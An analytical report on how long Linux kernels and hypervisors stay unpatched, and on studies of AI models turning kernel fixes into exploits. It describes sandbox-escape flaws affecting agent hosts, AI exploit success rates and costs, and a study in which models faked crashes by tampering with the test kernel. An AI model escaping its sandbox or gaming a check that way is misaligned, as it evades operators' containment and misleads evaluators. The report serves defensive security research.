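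The researchers also compared the curves with the dates when exploits appeared. In the median case, at most 14% of the vulnerable computers had the patch when the exploit appeared. All but one of the exploits they detected in real attacks appeared while more than half the computers were still vulnerable.

A half-life measures only how long it takes to patch the first half of computers, so Nappa and colleagues also recorded when 90% and 95% had the patch. The last 10% matter more than the first half to an attacker who needs only one vulnerable machine. In later figures for business software from Cyberwatching.eu's *Why are systems (still) not updated after all these attacks*, Chrome and Skype reach 50% after 18 and 17 days, but take 72 and 89 days to reach 90%.

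The study also found that patched computers can become vulnerable again when someone installs a product that includes an old version of a program, often without noticing, alongside the new one. A similar problem occurs on servers when an operator starts a new machine from an old disk image. On an agent host that creates and destroys virtual machines all day, one outdated image can put an old guest kernel back into use thousands of times.

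The 45-day figure does not apply directly to Linux servers, because it comes from desktop applications of more than a decade ago, when automatic updates were less common. Nappa and colleagues also identified versions from files, which would not work for kernels because a server can have the new version on disk while still running the old one. A researcher would have to record the running kernel instead.

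### General figures from security companies

The largest recent data set covers flaws in all kinds of software, so its figures are not specific to the kernel. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* analyses records from the scanners of more than 10,000 organisations, and Verizon used a shorter version in its 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*. Each record is one flaw on one machine, and every flaw is in the KEV catalogue.

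For the year to October 2025, Qualys had 527 million records, each covering one flaw on one machine. It measured the time from when CISA listed the flaw to when the organisation had dealt with it on that machine. After 7 days, 68% were still open, and after 28 days, 35% were. The share still open must therefore have fallen to half in about the third week.

After a year, 9% of the records, or about 47 million, were still open. Almost none would have been if the remaining records had continued to halve every three weeks. The share fell by only 0.7 percentage points over the last 12 weeks of that year, which suggests that organisations had mostly stopped working on them.

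The median time from listing to closure was 13 days, but that median includes only the flaws that organisations eventually closed. The survival curve also includes flaws that are still open, so it gives a longer half-life.

Kernels on servers may well be slower to patch than this average. In a smaller set of 52 well-known flaws, Qualys found that the median time to patch laptops and other user devices was consistently under 14 days. For network equipment and the supporting software on servers, the median was often several months, such as 125 days for a flaw in the WebLogic application server and 232 days for one in Cisco's network software. Qualys attributes the difference to manual updates, limits on downtime and fixed maintenance windows, all of which also affect kernel reboots. Qualys sells tools that automate patching, so it has an interest in making manual patching look ineffective,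 but the long delays fit what Cyberdine found on its own machines.

### The missing kernel data

Security companies wrote a great deal about Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia, but none appears to have published the share of servers still running a vulnerable kernel one week or one month after a fixed one became available.

Some companies could probably measure how long servers stay unpatched, because their software runs on large numbers of them, but they tend to publish figures about applications. Datadog (2026) reports that 87% of organisations run software with known, exploitable vulnerabilities, which doesn't measure how long any machine stays vulnerable. Sysdig reports that about 5.5% of the container images its customers run are vulnerable. Containers use the host's kernel, so the contents of an image cannot show whether that kernel has been patched.

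Outside researchers can't easily fill the gap. They can scan the internet for outdated web servers because those programs respond over the network, but such a scan can't detect a local kernel flaw. *Mind Your Own Business*, a study of 28,000 businesses, covered 73 million public-facing servers. A similar survey of kernels would require access inside each machine.

There is even less evidence about agent hosts. Daytona protected its whole fleet against Copy Fail in less than 12 hours, faster than Cloudflare's temporary block. But a single company's emergency response does not establish how soon its servers run an ordinary, unpublicised kernel fix. It is unclear whether any agent host regularly publishes the age of its running kernels. Dates of last reboot would be a useful substitute, since without live patching a machine cannot be running a kernel released after it last started.

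### Fragnesia, from May to October

Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300) is a local flaw with a CVSS score of 7.8. Its finder disclosed it on 13 May 2026 and published code that gives an ordinary user full control of a machine. EGI called the code a "very easy public exploit" in an advisory the same day. From then on, the length of the patch gap depended entirely on defenders.

Some unpatched servers were already protected against Fragnesia, because the temporary measures for Dirty Frag also blocked it, according to Ubuntu's *Fragnesia Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations*. But FORSMILE reports that these measures have side effects. One disables IPsec, a system for encrypting network traffic, and the other can disrupt sandboxed browsers and containers that run without administrator rights. An agent host may depend on both.

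The kernel project fixed Fragnesia in seven branches, from 5.10 to 7.0. Ubuntu shipped its fix in May, according to Cyberdine, and Intruder's *CVE-2026-46300* (2026) dates the CVE record to 23 May. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 28 October, 168 days after disclosure, and gave federal agencies until 31 October to act. It had listed Copy Fail two days after disclosure.

The October listing shows that CISA had evidence of a real attack by then, but not when attacks began. FORSMILE points out that CISA doesn't say how many attacks there were, when they happened or who carried them out, and that the entry describes how Fragnesia can be combined with two PHP flaws without stating that anyone had done so. Cyberdine nevertheless says attackers have been using Fragnesia "since 28 October", treating the listing date as the date of the first attack.

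Other evidence narrows the range only a little. In May, Microsoft's analysts had seen no sign of real attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Fragnesia*. That makes widespread early attacks less likely, but a few could have escaped notice. A Qualys notice that was online by June, *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability Exploited in Attacks (Fragnesia) (CVE-2026-46300)*, already refers to attacks in its title. A title is weak evidence, and this one may refer only to the public exploit code. The first attack could have come at any time between disclosure and the listing, or even before disclosure.

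For older flaws, the catalogue's listing date can be years later than the first attacks. Dirty Cow, a kernel flaw with a CVE number from 2016, entered the catalogue in March 2022, according to Tenable. Much of that delay arose because the catalogue did not exist until late 2021.

The starting date also matters for Cyberdine's own web server. Unless the company had blocked Fragnesia in some other way, the server was exposed for 132 days, from the release of the public exploit to the reboot on 22 September. But the reboot came 36 days before the KEV listing, and Qualys counts a fix made before the listing as "proactive" in its statistics.

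## How long do hypervisors stay unpatched?

Some large cloud providers have patched their hypervisors before a flaw became public, while many companies' servers have apparently gone unpatched for most of a year. The longest public record covers VMware ESXi, a hypervisor many companies run in their own data centres. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for vulnerable machines, counted the ESXi servers still vulnerable to two flaws from 2025, either of which lets an attacker with administrator rights in a virtual machine run code on the host.

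| Flaw | Date of count | Servers counted as vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-22224 | 5 March 2025 | About 41,450 |
| CVE-2025-22224 | 6 March 2025 | About 37,300 |
| CVE-2025-22224 | 8 January 2026 | Over 30,000, "could be vulnerable" |
| CVE-2025-41236 | 19 July 2025 | 17,238 |
| CVE-2025-41236 | 31 July 2025 | 12,544 |
| CVE-2025-41236 | 11 August 2025 | 16,439 |

On 4 March 2025, Broadcom, which owns VMware, disclosed and patched CVE-2025-22224 and two related flaws, and warned that attackers already seemed to be using all three. CISA immediately added them to its KEV catalogue, according to CRN's *Researchers*, which also gives Shadowserver's early counts. The January figure comes from SecurityWeek's *Exploit for VMware Zero-Day Flaws Likely Built a Year Before Public Disclosure* (2026). If these counts are accurate, the number of vulnerable servers fell by at most 28% in 309 days.

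Owners were no quicker to patch CVE-2025-41236, which a researcher had demonstrated at a public hacking contest. In heise online's *VMware ESXi, Fusion, Workstation* (2025), the number of unpatched servers fell by less than 5% between 19 July and 11 August. Qualys' customers did much better with KEV-listed flaws in general, since only 9% of their records were still open after a year. But those customers use a vulnerability scanner, and many owners of exposed ESXi servers may not.

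### What a scan from outside can miss

A remote scan like Shadowserver's normally relies on the version number a server reports. It doesn't show whether the owner has blocked the flaw in some other way, or whether anyone untrusted controls a virtual machine on that server. If a server drops out of the count, its owner may have patched it or only put it behind a firewall. Newly connected servers with old software raise the count.

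Some of the changes are probably counting errors. The total for CVE-2025-41236 dropped by 27% in 12 days and then almost fully recovered, and heise online found no explanation. Thousands of administrators are unlikely to have installed a patch and then removed it. BornCity's *Over 37,000 VMware ESXi servers vulnerable via CVE-2025-22224* (2025) describes a similar dip in the first days of March and suggests that some owners may have taken their servers offline for a day. The apparent fall from 41,450 to 37,300 happened in the same week, so it may not reflect any patching. Any half-life calculated from these counts would be rough.

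The two sets of counts also don't fit together well. ESXi patches are cumulative, so a server without the March patch also lacks the July one. The July count should therefore have been at least as large as the number of servers still missing the March patch, but it was only about half that number. Shadowserver may have treated old versions differently in the two counts.

The servers that Shadowserver's scans can reach are not typical either, because VMware administrators normally keep the management interface off the public internet. Those who don't may also be careless about patching, but companies that keep the interface behind a firewall may feel less urgency to patch. The scans miss all the vulnerable servers behind such firewalls. These servers are still exposed to a guest-to-host escape, which begins inside a virtual machine.

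Some owners cannot get a patch. ESXi 6.x and earlier versions are no longer supported and remain unpatched, according to Huntress' *The Great VM Escape*. Their owners have to move to a newer version, which can require new hardware or a new licence. Broadcom also generally limits patch downloads to customers with a current support contract, although it makes exceptions for some critical flaws. The published totals do not separate owners who could not get a patch from those who could but had not installed it.

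### An exploit that may be older than the patch

In December 2025, the security company Huntress stopped an intrusion in which the attacker had deployed a kit for escaping from ESXi virtual machines. The kit supported 155 builds of ESXi, from version 5.1 to 8.0. A file path in the exploit contained the date 19 February 2024, 379 days before Broadcom disclosed the flaws. Another path, containing the date 2 November 2023, belonged to a communication tool with no exploit code.

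These dates are folder names, and a developer can keep working in an old folder. The exploit's path names ESXi 8.0 Update 3, which VMware released in June 2024, so someone probably worked on this version of the kit after that. Huntress has only moderate confidence that the kit uses the three flaws from March 2025. If it does, and the folder dates are roughly right, someone was developing the exploit about a year before the patch. During that year, even servers that received every update immediately would have been vulnerable to it.

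The intrusion that Huntress stopped took place nine months after the patch came out, and the kit could still work on any unpatched server. Arete's *2025 VMware ESXi Vulnerability Exploited by Ransomware Groups* reports that ransomware groups are exploiting CVE-2025-22225, another of the three flaws.

### Six escapes from Linux virtual machines

Agent hosts often use KVM, the hypervisor inside the Linux kernel, either directly or through Firecracker. A KVM fix goes through the same stages as any other kernel fix, including the final live patch or reboot. Outside scans cannot detect a KVM host's kernel version, so there seem to be no counts like Shadowserver's for KVM. The evidence consists of the dates of individual flaws and a few operators' accounts.

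Researchers disclosed at least six guest-to-host flaws in Linux between June and November 2026. Five are in KVM, and the sixth, PwnEscape, is in the host kernel's networking code.

| Flaw | Hosts affected | Reported | Fixed upstream | Disclosed | Public attack code | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) | ARM | Not given | 5 June | By 15 June | Limited demonstration | None reported |
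| Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) | Intel and AMD, with nested virtualisation | Not given | 19 June | 6 July | Crashes the host | None reported |
| Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) | Intel and AMD | Not given | 21 July | Early August | Takes over the host | None reported |
| CVE-2026-89775 | ARM, with nested virtualisation | Not given | By 22 September | 16 September | None | None reported |
| PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) | Linux hosts, including those running Firecracker | 18 August to 1 September | By 15 October | By 15 October | Not stated | None reported |
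| CVE-2026-99312 | AMD, with nested virtualisation | 21 October | 2 November | 18 November | None | None reported |

The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that there were none. According to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026), no guidance exists for detecting past attempts to exploit CVE-2026-99312. A victim might therefore never learn of an attack.

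One researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, found ITScape, Januscape, Zapscape and CVE-2026-89775. Krčmář's *Januscape* reports that the Januscape flaw had been in the kernel since August 2010, and Fikar's *Zapscape* dates the Zapscape flaw to 2020. So many flaws were probably disclosed in one year because people had begun to look harder at old code, not because the code had become worse.

To exploit most of these flaws, an attacker needs administrator rights inside a guest. Antipov (2026) points out in *Арендовал виртуалку*, a Russian news report on ITScape, that cloud customers normally have those rights in the virtual machines they rent. Many agents also have administrator rights in their virtual machines.

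Three of the flaws affect only hosts that allow nested virtualisation, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines. The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026) reports that the feature is experimental and off by default on ARM processors. Current kernels turn it on by default on Intel and AMD processors, so VirtFusion's *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)*, a notice from a maker of virtual machine management software, warns that hosts are "exposed by default". Operators who have never considered the setting may have left it on even if no customer needs it.

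The fixes for Januscape and CVE-2026-99312 each took 15 days to get from the upstream kernel to the stable branches. Januscape was disclosed two days later and CVE-2026-99312 one day later. A distribution that waited for the stable release had almost no time to test a package before the flaw became public, although the fix had been visible upstream for more than two weeks.

CIQ, a company that supports Rocky Linux, included the fix for Zapscape in a routine kernel update on 31 July, before anyone had published the flaw. Customers who installed that update and rebooted promptly were already protected from it on the day of disclosure.

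On 22 September, six days after Kim published CVE-2026-89775, Ubuntu 26.04 was still vulnerable, including its kernels for Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Amazon's fix for its own affected kernel was also pending. However, few servers were likely to be at risk, because an attack would work only if the operator had turned on nested virtualisation.

### A leak from live agent sandboxes

PwnEscape is the flaw most directly relevant to agent hosts, because a researcher demonstrated part of it on a commercial service that runs agents' code. Vercel, a cloud company, runs each workload in its own Firecracker microVM and describes this as the standard way to run untrusted code for agents. In a challenge from 18 August to 1 September 2026, the company offered up to $1 million for breaking out of these sandboxes (Techzine's *Vercel offers $1 million for hacking its AI sandbox* (2026)).

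Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found that code inside a sandbox could read small pieces of the host's memory and repeat this indefinitely. Vercel confirmed the leak worked on its live service, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). Yibelo also crashed the host and took full control of it on his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's. Vercel said that none of the reports from the challenge showed anyone reading a customer's files or secrets.

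This research relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for reasoning. People directed the investigation and tested the model's findings on real kernels, so the case doesn't show what the model could have done alone.

The flaw was in code that the host's kernel runs for every sandbox, not in Firecracker itself, and pwn.ai found no mistake in Vercel's configuration. An operator who updated only Firecracker and the guests' kernels would still have been vulnerable, which is relevant to whether virtual machines are enough to contain agents.

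If Yibelo reported the flaw during the challenge, between 44 and 58 days passed before The Hacker News covered it on 15 October. Vercel could have protected its own servers during that time. Other companies whose hosts had the same kernel code could have done so only if someone warned them privately or they noticed the fix themselves.

### CVE-2026-99312, by date

Oren Yomtov of Terra Security found CVE-2026-99312 and reported it to DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, through its bug bounty programme. DigitalOcean confirmed that the exploit worked on its hosts and treated the flaw as critical. The researchers gained access to about 127 GB of the host's memory from a virtual machine they had rented. On a shared server, that can include memory used by other customers' virtual machines.

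The researchers made this memory read-only on DigitalOcean's server. On a server of their own with no other customers, they tested whether the flaw also let a guest change the host's memory, and it did. An attacker who can write to the host's memory could take control of the host, so the flaw is more serious than a leak.

The KVM maintainers learned of the flaw on 21 October and merged a fix on 2 November, 12 days later. The stable kernels came out on 17 November, and Terra published its research the next day. On 19 November, DigitalOcean told customers that it had protected its fleet with a live patch and that they didn't need to do anything.

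DigitalOcean had received the report through its own programme, so it probably knew about the flaw at least four weeks before the public did. It is not clear when the company applied the live patch, so its patch latency cannot be calculated.

People who ran their own servers were worse off. Just after disclosure, Elektronyk wrote in a Czech news item, *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD*, that distributions had no fixed kernels yet. On 21 November, Debian still listed its stable releases as vulnerable, according to KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* (2026). That was 19 days after the upstream fix but only 4 days after the stable kernel release.

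Fixes were also harder to get for older kernels. KBY Technologies found that the kernel project's record listed versions from 6.1 onwards as affected, but listed fixes only for the 6.12, 6.18 and 7.3 branches. An operator on an older branch would have had to change branches, wait for a distribution to adapt the fix, or turn off nested virtualisation.

Operators could turn the feature off quickly, but doing so could still interrupt customers. VirtFusion explains that an operator can't change the setting while any virtual machine is running on the host. An operator without enough spare servers to move its virtual machines would have had to stop them, much as it would for a reboot.

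Operators also got conflicting advice about urgency. The kernel's CVE team scored the flaw 8.8, while Red Hat gave it a preliminary score of 5.6, or "moderate", on the assumption that an attacker could only disrupt the host. The Register, a technology news site, called the flaw "modest" because exploiting it requires an AMD processor and nested virtualisation. KBY Technologies replied that these conditions limit the number of vulnerable machines but not the damage on each one. The higher score is the better guide for an operator that has AMD hosts, nested virtualisation turned on and strangers as customers.

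The flaw came from a security fix. According to the researchers, kernel developers repaired a different problem with nested virtualisation in 2022 but missed one part of the host's memory management. An operator who kept an AMD host up to date would have installed the flaw along with the fix.

### How clouds and smaller operators handled Januscape

Januscape allows the best comparison between operators because several wrote about their response to it. Their accounts differ on how dangerous the public code was. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) states that a working exploit came out with the disclosure. Krčmář reports that the finder had an unreleased exploit that took control of the host. OVHcloud, a large French cloud provider, tested the public code and found that it crashed an unpatched host in about two minutes, so the public code was a proof of concept.

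A crash alone was a serious danger for OVHcloud, which had tens of thousands of vulnerable hosts running about a million virtual machines. One customer trying out the public code could have interrupted several hundred others. The company also expected someone to publish a full exploit eventually.

*CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) patch campaign* (Levrard, 2026) describes OVHcloud's response day by day. The company received its alert on the afternoon of 7 July, the day after disclosure and 18 days after the fix entered the upstream kernel. Its engineers adapted the fix to their own kernel and tested it that evening. They began rebooting machines in Sydney the next morning, and the company had patched every machine by day 11 of the operation.

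OVHcloud had considered several alternatives:

- Waiting for an official kernel would have left the company dependent on someone else's schedule.
- Live patching would have required weaker security settings on the hosts and might have made them unstable.
- Turning off nested virtualisation might have broken customers' services, and OVHcloud needed the feature to move running virtual machines between hosts.
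- Moving every virtual machine to a patched host would have avoided interruptions but taken months.

The company used the last method for a small number of critical machines and rebooted the remaining hosts without asking each customer. It installed the fixed kernel on every host before the reboots began, so any host that an attacker crashed would have restarted with the fix.

DigitalOcean finished faster, eight days after disclosure. It used live patches on most of its fleet, according to a summary of Lisko's *Patching at Fleet Scale, Twice*. Several hundred hosts with older kernels took more work. DigitalOcean moved customers off some, upgraded others and wrote a separate patch for the rest.

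Smaller operators often had to wait for a fix before they could start patching. Cozystack makes software for companies that run their own clouds, and its users depended on Talos Linux for the host's kernel. When Cozystack published its advisory, every current version of Talos was still vulnerable. Claranet (2026) manages many servers that use the Proxmox virtualisation system, and Proxmox had no ready-made fixed kernel when Claranet learned of the flaw. On 13 July, a week after disclosure, SUSE was still working on a fix for its virtualisation product Harvester (2026). Ubuntu's first notice listed fixes as pending.

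AlmaLinux was faster than some distributions. It first offered its fixed kernels through a testing channel, and Lukoshko (2026) later announced in *Januscape and Bad Epoll* that they were ready for general use in all three affected releases. Operators willing to use a test version could therefore start patching earlier, as Ubuntu users could with the TCP flaw in October.

OVHcloud employs people who can build a kernel, so it had a fixed one within about a day of disclosure, but it then needed more than a week to reboot its hosts. A company with 20 hosts might reboot them all in one night, but it would first have to wait for its distribution to supply the fixed kernel.

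### When clouds patch before disclosure

Large cloud providers have the greatest advantage when someone warns them about a flaw privately. In August 2026, AMD disclosed a flaw called Safe RET, which could leak information between programs that the processor is supposed to keep apart. DigitalOcean could not fix it with a live patch and had to reboot about 1,600 hosts in 12 regions. According to the summary of Lisko's account, the company used its advance notice to test kernels, move customers' workloads and finish the reboots before the flaw became public.

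AMD had done something similar with an earlier flaw, CVE-2021-26339. DigitalOcean learned of it a few weeks before disclosure and moved customers' running virtual machines to patched hosts. In both cases, the company's patch latency measured from disclosure would be zero or negative.

Even very large cloud providers do not always get this warning. OVHcloud heard about Januscape only after disclosure, though tens of thousands of its hosts depended on the code. The kernel project's short embargoes leave little time to prepare privately. Processor makers can keep a flaw secret for longer because they don't have to publish every change to their products as they make it.

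Cloud customers usually learn very little about when their provider fixed a flaw. DigitalOcean (2026) confirmed in a short notice that it had applied the Safe RET fix to its AMD fleet, but gave no dates for the work. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, published a similarly brief notice, *CVE-2026-1386*, about a flaw in Firecracker. It explained that AWS's own services were unaffected because they restrict access to the relevant files. This helps a customer asking about that flaw, but it doesn't show how quickly AWS updates its hosts.

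Cloud providers have a security reason to withhold some details while they are patching. OVHcloud did not open a public status page at first, because the page would have revealed which regions still had unpatched machines. It also feared that wider publicity would prompt customers to try the public code. These reasons no longer apply once every host is patched, and OVHcloud published its account on 20 July, after it had finished patching.

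Published accounts also tend to describe emergencies, when companies move much faster than usual. Before Januscape, OVHcloud had always introduced such fixes over a long period, as virtual machines came and went and through some planned migrations. It has not published how long that took. In *Keeping a Hypervisor Fleet Up to Date with Minimal Customer Disruption*, a talk about Akamai's cloud, Kutlay (2026) explains why routine updates can be slow. Each restart may force the company to move virtual machines, and planners have to balance the disruption against spare capacity and deadlines.

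Providers of agent sandboxes also choose when to adopt a new version of the software that isolates each customer. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares five sandbox products, including how often their isolation software receives patches. It highlights each product's pin policy, its rule for staying on a particular version. A provider that pins an old version can leave customers without a fix that the software's developers have already released.

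## How quickly can AI models turn a patch or advisory into a working exploit?

An AI model that starts from a public Linux fix can crash an unpatched kernel in about 12 minutes and take full control of one in about 14 hours. Those were typical times for successful attempts in two 2026 studies. Many attempts failed, but OpenAI has since built stronger models than those in either study.

News reports tend to describe several different achievements as AI "hacking" a system. Four of them matter for the patch gap:

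- reproducing a known flaw, usually by making the vulnerable program crash
- writing an exploit that takes control of a test machine
- writing an exploit that works repeatedly, on different versions and on real devices
- finding a flaw that nobody has reported

A crash only interrupts the sessions on an agent host, while control of the kernel exposes every customer's files. Turning a crash into kernel control is usually the harder part of writing an exploit.

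In *ExploitBench*, Lee (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for counting a crash as a successful exploit. Lee instead grades models on 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to gaining full control. On 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, publicly available models did far worse than unreleased ones. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) applies a similar standard to the Linux and Windows kernels. A model passes only if an independent check confirms that it changed a specified part of the kernel's memory or settings.

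### Early scores on known flaws

In 2024, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the public descriptions of 15 known flaws, and it exploited 13 of them (87%). GPT-3.5, open-source models and commercial vulnerability scanners exploited none, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

Fifteen flaws are too few for a precise percentage. Even if they had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 62% to 96%. Tests on other flaws have given very different scores. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on a system that reproduces flaws automatically, cites a best result of 13% on 40 critical flaws in web applications and a result of 77% for one that specialises in JavaScript packages. The score depends at least as much on which flaws the researchers choose as on the model.

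A much larger test came in September 2025 with CVE-GENIE, a system that takes a CVE entry, rebuilds the vulnerable software in a virtual machine and tries to exploit it. Success meant retrieving a secret the researchers had hidden in the virtual machine. *FORGE* reports that CVE-GENIE succeeded on 51% of 841 flaws, in software written in 22 programming languages, at a cost of $2.77 per flaw.

Many of its failures had little to do with how hard the flaw was to exploit. In 110 cases the system could not set up the vulnerable software, which would not hinder an attacker whose target already runs it. Another 198 attempts reached a limit on time or cost, and 52 ended in other technical errors.

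### From a kernel fix to a crash

Both of those results are weak evidence about the Linux kernel, which is larger and harder to test than most programs. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, February 2026) was the first large study to test this on the kernel. It used 100 flaws from KernelCTF, a programme in which Google pays researchers who demonstrate attacks on the Linux kernel, so people had already shown that all 100 were exploitable.

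For each flaw, the researchers' system, K-REPRO, received only the change that fixed it, the developer's note on that change, and a virtual machine running the kernel from just before the fix. It had up to ten hours per flaw and no access to published exploits on the internet.

Success meant crashing the kernel. The researchers checked by hand that the stronger model's crashes came from the right flaw. They also found four cases where a model faked a crash by tampering with the running kernel, and counted those as failures.

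The stronger model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, reproduced 56 of the 100 flaws in a single run. Its successful attempts averaged 11.9 minutes and $2.49, and none took longer than 34 minutes. Failed attempts averaged 29 minutes and $5.96, so each success cost about $7 with the failures included. A second model, GPT-5.1 Codex on a lower reasoning setting, reproduced 47.

In a second run, the stronger model reproduced 52 flaws, bringing the number reproduced across both runs to 63. A third attempt at the remaining flaws added one more, and further attempts added none, so the model reproduced 64% of the flaws in total.

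Race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of two operations, were much harder for the model than other flaws. It reproduced only 7 of the 24 race conditions, compared with 49 of the other 76 flaws. It reproduced 59% of the flaws fixed before its training data ended and 52% of those fixed later. That difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, so the model was probably not just repeating published exploits from its training data.

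The kernel team tends to leave security fixes unmarked. In the study, the model still reproduced 6 of the 13 flaws whose developer notes did not indicate a problem that anyone could trigger, compared with 44 of the 79 whose notes mentioned such a problem and 6 of the 8 whose notes explained how to trigger it. The groups are small, but an uninformative note does not seem to offer much protection once someone has picked out the fix.

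These crashes are far from giving an attacker control of the server. Pu and colleagues also ran the kernels with a detector that exposes memory errors as they happen, so some of the programs might have no visible effect on an ordinary server. But GPT-5.1 Codex Max is now several generations old, and a current model would probably reproduce more than 56%.

### From a crash to control

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested the next step. Models received an input that already triggered a flaw and a description of the flaw, but not the fix, and had two hours to produce an exploit. To succeed, a model had to use the assigned flaw to run code with privileges it should not have, and retrieve a secret to prove it.

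The test contained 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The 193 kernel flaws separated the models most sharply:

| Model | Kernel flaws exploited, of 193 | Still exploited with standard defences on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.1 | 0 | – |

Even GPT-5.5 exploited only 11% of the kernel flaws in ExploitGym, and 4% with the defences on. K-REPRO could trigger crashes with a much larger share, 56%, but its flaws were different. Some of the ExploitGym flaws came from automatic crash reports and may be impossible to exploit.

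Across all three kinds of software, GPT-5.5's successful attempts took 50 minutes and cost $23 on average. Including failed attempts, the cost per success was about $259. The two-hour limit kept the models from producing more exploits. Claude Mythos Preview, given six hours per flaw, was still producing new ones near the end of that time.

GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret 90 times through a flaw other than the one it was assigned, and Mythos Preview did so 69 times. Usually the model had found a more useful mistake in nearby code. Occasionally it abandoned the assigned flaw as unworkable and searched for another. These runs would be successes for an attacker, but Wang and colleagues did not count them.

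Anthropic's own tests suggest how quickly models have improved at writing exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment using flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, all of which Mozilla had already fixed in the next version. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When the experiment was repeated with Mythos Preview, it wrote 181 working exploits.

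Carlini and colleagues also report that Mythos Preview wrote local privilege escalation exploits for Linux without human help. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it one evening to find flaws that would let them run code on a remote machine, and had a complete exploit by the next morning. Anthropic did not train the model specifically for this and attributes the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which suggests that later general-purpose models will have it too.

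### From a kernel fix to a working phone exploit

The study closest to a real patch-gap attack concerns Android phones, which run a version of the Linux kernel. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) started from public upstream fixes and tried to produce an ordinary app that takes full control of the phone. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without web access and with a spending limit of $1,250 per flaw.

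An exploit counted only if it worked on a fresh virtual phone that the model could not otherwise reach, with Android's normal defences on. A separate review then confirmed that it used the right flaw. The researchers began with every Linux CVE published over 33 months that had a fix they could examine, and removed the ones that did not apply:

| Stage | Flaws remaining |
|---|---|
| Linux CVEs, January 2024 to September 2026 | 10,301 |
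| In code that an Android app might reach | 1,233 |
| Might corrupt or leak memory | 612 |
| Present and apparently reachable in an Android kernel | 152 |
| Reproduced from an ordinary app | 38 |
| Full control, independently verified | 17 |

The 17 exploits took a median of 14.3 hours of the model's working time and $321, counted from the first attempt to reproduce the flaw. The working time excludes pauses between the model's turns, so the elapsed time may have been longer. Including the screening and all the failed attempts, the project spent $28,770 on the model, or $1,692 per exploit.

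The model reproduced 21 flaws that it did not verifiably exploit. It reached the spending limit on 16 of them and gave up on the other five after concluding that they offered no route to control. A better-funded attacker would probably have produced more than 17 exploits.

Ten of the model's 17 exploits were for flaws with no published exploit that the researchers could find, so it did more than replace a web search. People had already published exploits for ten of the 38 flaws, and the model succeeded on seven of those.

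### Does the exploit work anywhere else?

An exploit that works once on one test machine may fail on the next, so Shehada and Qian ran each of their 17 exploits ten times on freshly started virtual phones. The median success rate was 90%, and seven worked every time. Two were unreliable, succeeding in 30% and 10% of runs, because they depended on very precise timing.

They then asked the model to adapt each exploit to a later version of the same kernel branch and to a neighbouring branch. It succeeded in all 34 cases. The median cost was about $12 for the same branch and $33 for the neighbouring one, a small fraction of what the original exploit cost.

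The researchers also tested adapted exploits for nine of the flaws on real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones. The exploits worked in 12 of 14 trials, with at least one success for each flaw.

These results weaken the argument that the variety of Linux kernels in use protects servers. An attacker who has one exploit may be able to adapt it to the next version for less than the price of a textbook. But Google builds all the kernels in this test from closely related code, and the kernels from Ubuntu, Red Hat and SUSE may differ more from each other.

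It is hard to say whether servers would be easier or harder targets than phones. Of the 114 flaws the model could not reproduce, Android's permissions blocked over 60%, and about 20% were in features the target had switched off. An ordinary account on a Linux server can usually reach more of the kernel than an Android app can, so the model might have reproduced more of those flaws there. A host that restricts its agents as tightly as Android restricts apps would get some of the same protection.

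The project spent $749 to have a model judge the effects of the 1,233 flaws in reachable code. Developers made over 200,000 upstream changes in the same period, and Shehada and Qian estimate that screening all of them for important fixes in the same way would cost about $15,000. An attacker could therefore do this first round of sorting for roughly $450 a month, without waiting for a CVE number. Further checks and writing the exploits would cost extra.

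Defenders who rely on official bulletins may have less information. Only three of the 17 exploited flaws had appeared in Google's Android Security Bulletins when the researchers wrote their paper. Fixes that reached the tested Pixel phones arrived a median of 181 days after the upstream change.

An attacker needs only one working exploit at any given time. The 17 successes, out of 10,301 flaws, included at least one that worked at every point from August 2024, when the Pixel 9 came out, to October 2026.

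### Finding flaws that nobody has fixed

In October 2026, OpenAI had an unreleased security model search the Linux kernel for flaws, try to exploit them and write patches. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that one run validated 948 local privilege escalation flaws at an API cost of $1.2 million.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that OpenAI started with 2,308 possible flaws. The model reproduced 1,724 of them and produced 1,169 working exploits. After removing variants of the same problem, OpenAI counted 948 distinct flaws. Each exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of a virtual machine running a standard Linux distribution with its usual protections on. The run and its analysis took ten days.

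The kernel project usually takes more than two months to issue 948 CVE numbers, and most of those are for less serious bugs.

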